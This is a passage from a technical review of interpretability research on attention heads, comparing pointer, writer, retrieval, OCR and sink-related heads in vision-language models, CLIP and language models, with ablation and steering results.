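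The models answered far fewer questions correctly than we would expect from this head's accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-8B, L21H10 picked the right image 83.2% of the time. If the model had answered correctly in all those cases and guessed yes or no in the rest, it would have scored about 92%, but it scored 67.6%. The model may not use this head's choice, or it may find the right image and then fail to detect the bottle.

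### Why the same head recurs

Models that share a language model have similar pointer heads. The two 8B models share 86 of their top 100, and the two 4B models share 80. Within each pair, the top three heads are the same. Park, Choi and colleagues also found strong overlap for heads that locate objects.

But models with different language models overlap almost as much, sharing 75 to 85 of their top 100 heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, so in two networks trained from separate random starts, heads with the same role would have the same number only by chance. The language models in the 4B and 8B versions therefore probably share some of their training history. Park, Yu and colleagues suggest that the same heads may recur because of the architecture or training on multiple images, but neither would explain why the numbers match.

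Results from three more models are better evidence that pointer heads are common. The best head scored 96.2% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 87.4% in Pixtral-12B and 84.4% in InternVL3.5-14B.

### Writer heads

To test what a head writes, the researchers took the weighted sum of its values at the same position, $o_p$. They trained a separate retriever for each head, consisting of two matrices $F$ and $G$. One maps the head's output into a new space, and the other maps an image into the same space. Each image $i$ starts as the average of its tokens, $e_i$, and its score is

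$$s_i = \cos(F o_p,\; G e_i)$$

The retriever then had to pick the target photo from 1,200 candidates not seen in training. With the best head in each model, it succeeded in 47.2% to 59.5% of cases. Heads with high scores are called writer heads.

The median head scored 7.7% to 10.1%, about 100 times better than random guessing, but the words in the prompt could explain this. A head that carried only the word "zebra" would narrow the search to photos of zebras, and according to a later control, guessing among candidates of the right category would be correct 6% to 9% of the time. The prompt also contains the correct caption, usually before the position where the researchers read the output, so the caption could supply further details about the photo.

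Two controls show that text is only part of the explanation. In the first, the retriever had to distinguish the target object from others of the same category, and the top 100 heads succeeded in 42–48% of cases on average. The second tested writer heads that were not among the top pointers. Removing the target photo's contribution from their output cut the average score by about half, from 28.5–35.2% to roughly 13–19%. The remaining score comes mostly from text.

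### Pointing and writing overlap only partly

Only 35 to 47 heads rank in the top 100 both as pointers and as writers. Two unrelated rankings would have about nine in common.

| Model | Best pointer score | L21H10 with ten images | Heads on both lists | Writer rank of L21H10 | Pointer rank of the best writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.866 | 0.794 | 42 | 33 | 22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.890 | 0.787 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
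| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.905 | 0.836 | 43 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.922 | 0.832 | 35 | 55 | 37 |

The best head on each list is also on the other list, so the strongest pointers and writers aren't separate kinds of head. The rankings differ mostly further down. Among heads with pointer scores between 0.30 and 0.40, the writer score at the 90th percentile was about four times the score at the 10th. Heads can therefore attend to the right photo about equally often but write very different amounts of information about it.

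Noise in the retrievers can't explain the disagreement, because retraining them reproduced 93 to 96 of the top 100 writers. The difference between the tests may explain some of it, since the pointer test has five or six candidate photos and the writer test has 1,200. When the researchers limited the writer test to the photos in the prompt, the new ranking was still closer to the original writer ranking than to the pointer ranking. However, most heads scored close to the maximum on this easier test, so its ranking is unreliable.

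Writer heads that aren't top pointers still give the target photo 2.1 to 4.0 times as much attention as random heads from the same layers do. This may not be more than they give any other photo in the prompt, but it can still bring useful information into the output.

### Which heads does the model need?

Park, Yu and colleagues tested which heads the model needs on *Visual Haystacks* by removing three groups: heads on both lists, heads that are only pointers and heads that are only writers. They set each head's output to zero from the first word that identifies the image until the end of the prompt. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads, drawn three times from the whole model.

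On average across the four main models, removing heads on both lists caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. Removing only writers had about the same effect as removing random heads. The effect of removing only pointers depended on the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was close to the control. In InternVL3.5-8B, with at least five images and at least 25 heads removed, it lowered accuracy at least as much as removing heads on both lists.

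The pattern was clearest in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The last three columns show the change in accuracy compared with removing random heads, in percentage points.

| Images | Original accuracy (%) | Heads removed | Both lists | Pointers only | Writers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1 | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 30 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
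| 10 | 63.7 | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

The drops are smaller with more images partly because the questions have yes-or-no answers. At 63.7%, the model is less than 14 points above guessing.

These results suggest that a head matters most if it both points and writes, but the groups also differ in how well they point. The researchers removed heads in order of pointer rank, and the group on both lists includes the best pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five heads in that group have pointer ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, while the first five pointers-only heads have ranks 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Better pointing could therefore explain some of the difference in the effect of removing each group.

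The comparison is fairer in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the first five heads that appear on both lists have pointer ranks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, and the first five pointers-only heads have ranks 4, 5, 7, 8 and 12. The pointers-only heads had little effect despite pointing almost as well, which suggests that writing matters. Comparing heads with equal pointer scores and different writer scores would test this more directly.

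### Information that the model may never use

The retrievers are a kind of probe, so they may find information that the model never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the shortcomings of probes.

The writers-only heads may be an example. A trained retriever can identify the photo from their output, but removing them hardly affects the answers. Other heads could be supplying the same information, so the removal doesn't prove that the model ignores these heads' output. Park, Yu and colleagues accept that a writer score measures what a retriever can recover, not what the model uses.

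The objection also applies to heads on both lists. The model needs them, and their output identifies the photo, but the model might need them for something else in that output. To test this, one could remove only the directions in a head's output that the retriever uses. If this lowered accuracy as much as removing the whole head did, the model would very likely be using the information that the retriever found.

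*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) uses head outputs without training a retriever. For each head, the method averages the outputs for a few labeled examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the closest average. The final prediction is a vote among a small set of selected heads. This works as a classifier, but here too the model itself may not use those outputs to answer.

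### Reading head outputs as words

*Head Pursuit* (Basile et al., NeurIPS, December 2025) describes head outputs with tokens from the model's unembedding matrix. The matrix is already part of the model, so the method doesn't need to train anything for each head.

An older technique, the logit lens, compares an internal vector with every row of this table and lists the tokens that match best. The logit lens treats each example separately and tends to return variants of the same word. For a head in the language model Mistral-7B, the most frequent results included "American", "Americans" and "America". *Head Pursuit* instead looks for a set of tokens that together describe the head's outputs over many examples. It chooses them by simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, the close relative of TextSpan. Each round picks the token that best matches what is left of the outputs after subtracting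 their best reconstruction using the tokens already picked. For the same Mistral head, it returned "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", which makes "nationality" a more obvious label.

A head's score for a concept such as color is the share of its variance that the color words explain. If those words leave 40% of the variance unexplained, the score is 0.6. Every head's score uses the same words, so a longer list doesn't favor one head over another.

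A head with a low score may still carry information about color. The table is suited to vectors at the end of the network, and a middle layer may represent color in a form that later layers have yet to turn into words. A trained retriever could find information that *Head Pursuit* might miss. The advantage of the fixed table is that a good match can't come from training a probe to fit the head.

### Effects on text

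Basile and colleagues tested the selected heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. This is a stronger intervention than removing them, because a head that added $h$ to the residual stream now adds $-h$ instead of zero. As controls, they used ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.

Reversing eight of Mistral-7B's heads, or 0.8%, was enough to noticeably lower its scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered both scores equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but were not specific to countries.

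The researchers also tried to make the model's text less toxic. They found the heads to change using a list of words that another language model had extracted from Mistral's toxic responses. Reversing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Reversing random heads typically increased the number by 13% on the first set and reduced it by 5% on the second. Toxic words that the researchers had left off the list also became less common, so the heads' effect extends beyond the words used to find them.

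### Effects on image classification

For image tasks, Basile and colleagues applied the method to the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They averaged each head's output over the image patches and used the class names as the word list. The table shows accuracy after reversing the selected heads, as a share of the original accuracy.

| Dataset | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 32 random heads (median) |
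|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Editing about 1% of the heads ruined performance on traffic signs but had no effect on textures. Editing 32 heads sharply reduced accuracy on every dataset.

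Heads selected for one dataset also affected related ones. MNIST and SVHN share many of their selected heads, and reversing the heads selected for either one also hurt traffic-sign recognition, presumably because many signs contain numbers. This is better evidence for number heads than the drop on MNIST alone.

The test doesn't show whether the model stopped recognizing the images or only stopped writing their names. Basile and colleagues chose heads whose outputs resemble the class names, so reversing them pushes the model directly away from the correct word. With 32 heads reversed, LLaVA-NeXT-13B's accuracy on MNIST fell to zero, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the model must have avoided the correct digit or stopped giving valid answers. To separate recognition from naming, one could ask the model whether two pictures show the same digit, which it can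 answer without writing a number.

Selecting heads without the class names, using keywords that another vision-language model wrote about the images, reportedly gave similar results. The effect therefore doesn't depend on knowing the possible answers in advance.

### Effects on captions

The captioning test shows that the selected heads can be specific to a concept. Basile and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT-7B describe photos from the Flickr30k dataset while they reversed the outputs of 16 heads or multiplied them by five. They counted words related to the concept and measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones written by people. All figures are relative to the unchanged model.

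| Concept | Words after reversal | Quality | Words after strengthening | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |

Reversing the color heads, for example, changed "pink sweater" to "sweater" in a caption about a dachshund. Most of the caption remained, so the effect was much narrower than general damage. Reversing random heads from the same layers typically left the number of concept words unchanged or slightly higher.

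But the counts don't show whether the added words are true. When the researchers strengthened the quantity heads, a caption about "two women" walking dogs became one about "three people" walking two dogs. The heads make number words more likely, but they could do that without passing on the correct number. Checking the added colors and numbers against the photos would show how much information these heads carry about the image.

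The method is also less reliable in some other models. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 random heads from the same layers as the color heads reduced caption quality to about a quarter of its original level, so editing that many heads can't reveal much about color. In the same model, some words in the sentiment list consisted of several tokens, which led the method to select heads that write individual letters. Basile and colleagues therefore limited the list to words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary.

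## How do these roles compare with those of language-model heads?

A CLIP head is usually labeled by a property of the image, such as color or location, whereas the best-known heads in language models are mostly labeled by an operation, such as copying a word or suppressing one. Much of the work on language models came first, and several searches for visual heads used methods from it.

### Copying, moving and looking up

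An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" once, the head makes "Potter" more likely when "Harry" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to a position whose preceding token was "Harry". That position holds "Potter", so the head raises the score of "Potter".

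Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens followed immediately by the same sequence. During the repeat, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output has to make that token more likely. Because the sequence has no meaning, a head that passes this test must follow a rule that works for any content.

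Language models usually predict later words better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability to use context as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens, and found that it improved sharply during training just as induction heads formed. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced the ability, but the evidence that they account for most of it in large models was only correlational.

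Later tests have had mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task shared by the examples in a prompt.

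*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified other operations by tracing how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise the score of "Mary".

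The same study found backup name-mover heads, which take over when the regular ones are removed. Researchers often suspect this kind of compensation when removing a few visual heads has little effect.

Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in an unrelated text and asked the model a question that required repeating it. A head gets credit for a token the model writes if the head attends most to that same token in the hidden sentence. A head that does this for 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9.

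About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 on average. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, or about 5% of all heads, lowered every tested model's score on the task to below 50, while removing random heads did much less damage. Models without their retrieval heads still wrote fluent sentences but got facts wrong. Vision-language models often fail in the same way when they lose heads that process the image.

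### A scheme with four stages

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, sort dozens of roles into four stages:

- **Knowledge recalling:** memory heads bring in facts that the model learned in training.
- **In-context identification:** previous-token, duplicate-token, retrieval and name-mover heads find and gather information in the prompt.
- **Latent reasoning:** induction heads continue patterns, and successor heads go from one item in an ordered series to the next.
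- **Expression preparation:** amplification heads strengthen the chosen answer before the model writes it.

A model can move back and forth between the stages. Zheng and colleagues based the stages on accounts of human problem solving, so the scheme is better understood as a way to organize findings than as a mechanism found in a model.

Some of the survey's placements are debatable. It puts duplicate-token heads under identification and induction heads under reasoning, although *Interpretability in the Wild* found that both perform the same function in GPT-2 small. The survey also lists heads for a sentence's subject and relation under identification, but assigns them to knowledge recall in its example with Mary and John.

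The survey also includes some roles named after content, such as heads that summarize sentiment, so the contrast with CLIP is one of emphasis.

### Why CLIP labels name properties

For a language model, the weights alone can reveal some operations. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Ignoring layer normalization and the other layers, a head's effect on these scores is

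$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The entry $M_{y,t}$ measures how much the head raises the score of token $y$ when it attends to token $t$. A copying head has large positive entries where $y = t$, and a head that suppresses copying has negative ones. In a successor head, the entry is large when $y$ follows $t$, as "Tuesday" follows "Monday". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) groups several roles in this way, by what the heads' weights do.

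These labels describe how $y$ relates to $t$, whereas a label such as "months" describes only which tokens $y$ the head favors. A head can have both kinds of label. For example, a head that copies only month names is both a copying head and a month head.

CLIP has no direct equivalent of $y = t$, because its inputs are patches and its outputs are compared with captions. Its late heads also all have roughly the same role at the class token, gathering information from the patches. "Mover" would describe nearly all of them, so researchers need to tell them apart by the content they gather.

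The labeling method also affects the comparison. TextSpan chooses from sentences about images, so it can't return "copies the preceding patch". When Basile and colleagues applied a similar method to the language model Mistral-7B, they also got property labels. They labeled one head "politics", with a list that included "Soviet", "Obama" and "Biden", and another "numbers", with a list that included "9", "1" and "five". The lists don't show whether the "numbers" head copies numbers from the question or recalls them from training.

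Tests designed to detect operations have the opposite limitation, since a sequence of random tokens can show that a head copies but not that it specializes in politics. Much of the contrast between CLIP and language models could therefore come from what researchers chose to measure.

Training probably explains some of the difference too. A language model has to predict a token at every position, and copying an earlier token often helps. CLIP only has to produce one good vector for the whole image.

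*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) indirectly supports this explanation. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads in a test with 128-token sequences. Models with a built-in copying component had only 4, yet they copied better. The number of heads that learn an operation evidently depends on whether the rest of the model already provides it. By the same reasoning, a model that gains little from copying may learn few heads for it, but the experiment didn't include image models.

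The CLIP surveys could miss heads that work through later layers, because describing a head's direct contribution to the output wouldn't reveal its purpose. In language models, previous-token heads supply information that induction heads use to find the right token, and S-inhibition heads change where name-mover heads attend. The main CLIP survey also covers only 64 of the image encoder's 384 heads.

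### Looking for operations in image encoders

Some roles in image encoders resemble operations. The Corner, Edges and Modulus heads that Joseph found in a vision transformer attend according to position, much like previous-token heads. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* labels heads as collaborative or redundant according to how they relate to one another. Establishing a mechanism like induction would also require showing that one head's output controls where another attends.

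The test for induction heads could be adapted to images. If the same two random patches, A and B, appeared side by side in two parts of an image, an induction-like head at the second A would attend to the first B.

In CLIP, however, every patch can attend to every other, so the second A can get the same information from the B right next to it. Copying would be more useful in an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches. If the second B were hidden, the first would show what belonged there, so such an encoder would be a better place than CLIP to look for visual induction heads.

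### Vision-language heads combine both kinds of role

The language model inside a vision-language model predicts tokens and can attend to earlier parts of the prompt, so roles like retrieval also apply to it. But part of the prompt is an image, and researchers often define roles by the kind of visual content involved. For example, an OCR head retrieves only text. Jiang and colleagues' eight functions include both visual roles, such as recognizing colors and shapes, and more general ones, such as inference and decision-making.

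The table compares some visual roles with their closest counterparts in language models. The counterparts are similar in function, but the same heads don't necessarily perform both roles.

| Role | Model type | How researchers define it | Evidence | Language-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color head | CLIP image encoder | Sentences that match how its output varies | Image searches return similar colors, judged by eye | Property heads, such as "numbers" in Mistral-7B |
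| Location head | CLIP image encoder | Sentences that match how its output varies | Removal makes CLIP rely less on backgrounds and worse at naming countries | "Nationality" head in Mistral-7B |
| Edges Head | Vision transformer | Attention pattern on the patch grid | Preliminary, from attention maps | Positional heads |
| Localization head | Vision-language model | Compact attention to the image from the end of a phrase | Maps overlap with the object, but removing three heads did not lower accuracy on a sketch task | Retrieval head, loosely |
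| Visual retrieval head | Vision-language model | Attention to the correct region while the model answers | Removing 20 heads ruins grounding in most models | Retrieval head |
| OCR head | Vision-language model | Strongest attention on the answer's patches | Removing 20 heads hurts document questions much more than plain-text ones | Retrieval head |
| Counting aggregation head | Vision-language model | Output decodes to the correct number | Replacing its output shifts the answer's score | Name-mover head, loosely |

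Retrieval heads for text and images also seem to affect reasoning in similar ways. In Wu and colleagues' tests on text, removing retrieval heads hardly affected performance when the model answered directly, but hurt it when the model reasoned step by step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model answered directly mostly from stored knowledge, but had to look back at the question and its own earlier steps when reasoning.

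*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* found a similar difference in Qwen3-VL-8B on four visual reasoning benchmarks. Removing the model's multimodal retrieval heads lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 points for direct answers and 38.8 points for step-by-step reasoning. Direct answers probably suffered here because the model can't have learned the contents of a new image in training. The larger loss with reasoning may mean that the model repeatedly retrieves information from the image, but errors can also build up more over longer answers.

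### Do OCR heads differ from text-retrieval heads?

Baek and colleagues conclude that OCR heads are clearly distinct from retrieval heads. For heads that scored above 0.1, the Jaccard similarity of the two groups (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B.

These values understate the overlap because the groups differ in size, with 91.3% more OCR heads on average. If there are $n$ retrieval heads, $1.913n$ OCR heads and $x$ heads in both groups, then

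$$J = \frac{x}{2.913n - x}, \qquad x = \frac{2.913\,J}{1+J}\,n$$

In Qwen2-VL-7B, the Jaccard similarity between retrieval heads and OCR heads is 0.347. If the average size difference between the two sets holds for this model, about three quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads. Even if all of them were, the similarity would be only 0.52. For InternVL2-8B, the same calculation gives about one third of retrieval heads.

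Another result from Baek and colleagues also suggests that the overlap is mostly in one direction, with the strongest retrieval heads attending to text in images but the strongest OCR heads rarely copying from ordinary text. In tests of Qwen2-VL-7B on reasoning about text in images, the top ten retrieval heads had an average retrieval score of 0.47 and an average OCR score of 0.29. The top ten OCR heads averaged 0.40 for OCR but only 0.01 for retrieval.

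Removing the heads gives similar results. In Qwen2-VL-7B, removing the top 20 retrieval heads lowered the score from 58.0 to 36.4 on Natural Questions, a plain-text benchmark, and from 76.3 to 67.1 on DocVQA, which uses scanned documents. Removing 20 OCR heads instead mainly hurt the document tasks.

The separation was clearer in InternVL2-8B, where the two groups overlap less. Removing its retrieval heads lowered the DocVQA score only from 39.1 to 38.2, but lowered the score on the text-only HotpotQA from 35.8 to 25.7. The effect on text wasn't consistent, since the Natural Questions score didn't fall.

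Baek and colleagues also report that OCR heads are more common than retrieval heads and respond more consistently to different parts of an answer, but looser scoring for OCR heads could explain both differences. An OCR head can get full credit for the answer 1234 by attending only to the 1, while a retrieval head that did the same would score 0.25.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* avoids this problem by using the same score for text and images, the total attention from the question to the evidence. It hid the same sentences either as ordinary text or as pictures of text. The pictures mostly engaged text-retrieval heads, which suggests that text and image retrieval have more in common than Baek and colleagues' conclusion implies. But the studies tested different models and measured attention from different tokens, so the scoring rule may not fully explain the disagreement.

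### Are visual roles inherited from the language model?

Most vision-language models start from a language model already trained on text. Their visual heads might have had a related role before image training, or might have acquired a new one during it.

The evidence suggests that models inherit their text-retrieval heads from the base language model. Wu and colleagues found that further training on longer texts or conversations left these heads mostly unchanged. The heads' retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 between each base model and its later versions, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

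*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* extended this comparison to image training. It ranked heads by text retrieval in Qwen3-8B, which takes only text, and in Qwen3-VL-8B. Of the 58 highest-scoring heads in the vision-language model, 46 were also among the highest-scoring in the text-only model, compared with about three expected by chance. Two versions of Gemma3-12B shared 34 of 39 heads, but that comparison tested the effect of instruction training, not image training.

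The study concludes that multimodal retrieval heads come from pretraining. The results support this for text retrieval, but the study didn't make the same comparison for image retrieval. A text-only model can't be tested on image retrieval, so the evidence would have to be indirect. For example, one could check whether the heads that retrieve images in Qwen3-VL-8B had unusually high text-retrieval scores in Qwen3-8B.

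The study also found that some heads retrieve information from both text and images, while others retrieve from only one. When Park, Choi and colleagues removed text-retrieval heads, accuracy at locating objects fell much less than when they removed the same number of visual retrieval heads. The visual heads therefore can't simply be the strongest text-retrieval heads, although they could have had a weaker retrieval role before image training.

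Vision-language models built on the same language model tend to use the same heads for visual tasks, even with different vision encoders. The heads may have had a suitable role before image training, or similar image training may have changed them in similar ways. Measuring the heads at several points during image training would help distinguish these explanations.

### Attention sinks in text and images

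In language models, many heads put much of their attention on tokens with little meaning, such as the start-of-text marker or a comma, called attention sinks. One explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. If the sink's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When a model hallucinated an answer instead of retrieving the hidden sentence, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. A head with a clear role can therefore still attend to an attention sink much of the time.

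Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found similar sinks among image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, some patches received high attention whether the current word was "knife" or "cup". Most were in the background. Their vectors had extremely large values in the same dimensions as the start marker, numbers 1,415 and 2,533 of 4,096. For a vector $x$ with $D$ numbers, Kang and colleagues measured this as

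$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and counted a token as a sink if the result was at least 20. At that threshold, a single number accounts for nearly 10% of the vector's squared length, since 20²/4,096 is 0.098.

Preventing the text from attending to the visual sinks barely affected performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks also added much shorter vectors to the residual stream than other image tokens did. Background patches may be less useful whether or not they are sinks, so blocking random background patches would have been a stricter control. The short vectors are better evidence that the sinks contribute little despite the attention they receive.

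Searches for heads with concentrated attention, such as Bi and colleagues' search, can wrongly select heads that mostly attend to sinks. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues discarded heads that put less than 20% of their attention on the image. From the rest, they selected heads that put a large share of their image attention on tokens other than sinks. They call these "image-centric heads".

They then took 60% of the attention each selected head gave to text and image sinks and moved it to the other image tokens. For example, a head that gave 0.5 of its attention to sinks and 0.2 to other image tokens would now give those other tokens 0.5. This large change in attention raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy only slightly, from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, and from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE.

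Applying the same change to every head reduced scores on three benchmarks to zero because the model could no longer produce usable answers. The sinks therefore seem to matter for some heads, even though the image patches that serve as sinks contain little useful information.

Kang and colleagues conclude that visual sinks come from a mechanism inherited from the language model. The shared dimensions match those in Llama 2, LLaVA's original language model, which supports this conclusion. But the inherited mechanism doesn't explain why particular patches become sinks. Vision transformers also have background patches that attract unusual amounts of attention, so the process may begin in the image encoder. One could test this by checking whether the patches that become sinks in LLaVA already stand out in CLIP.
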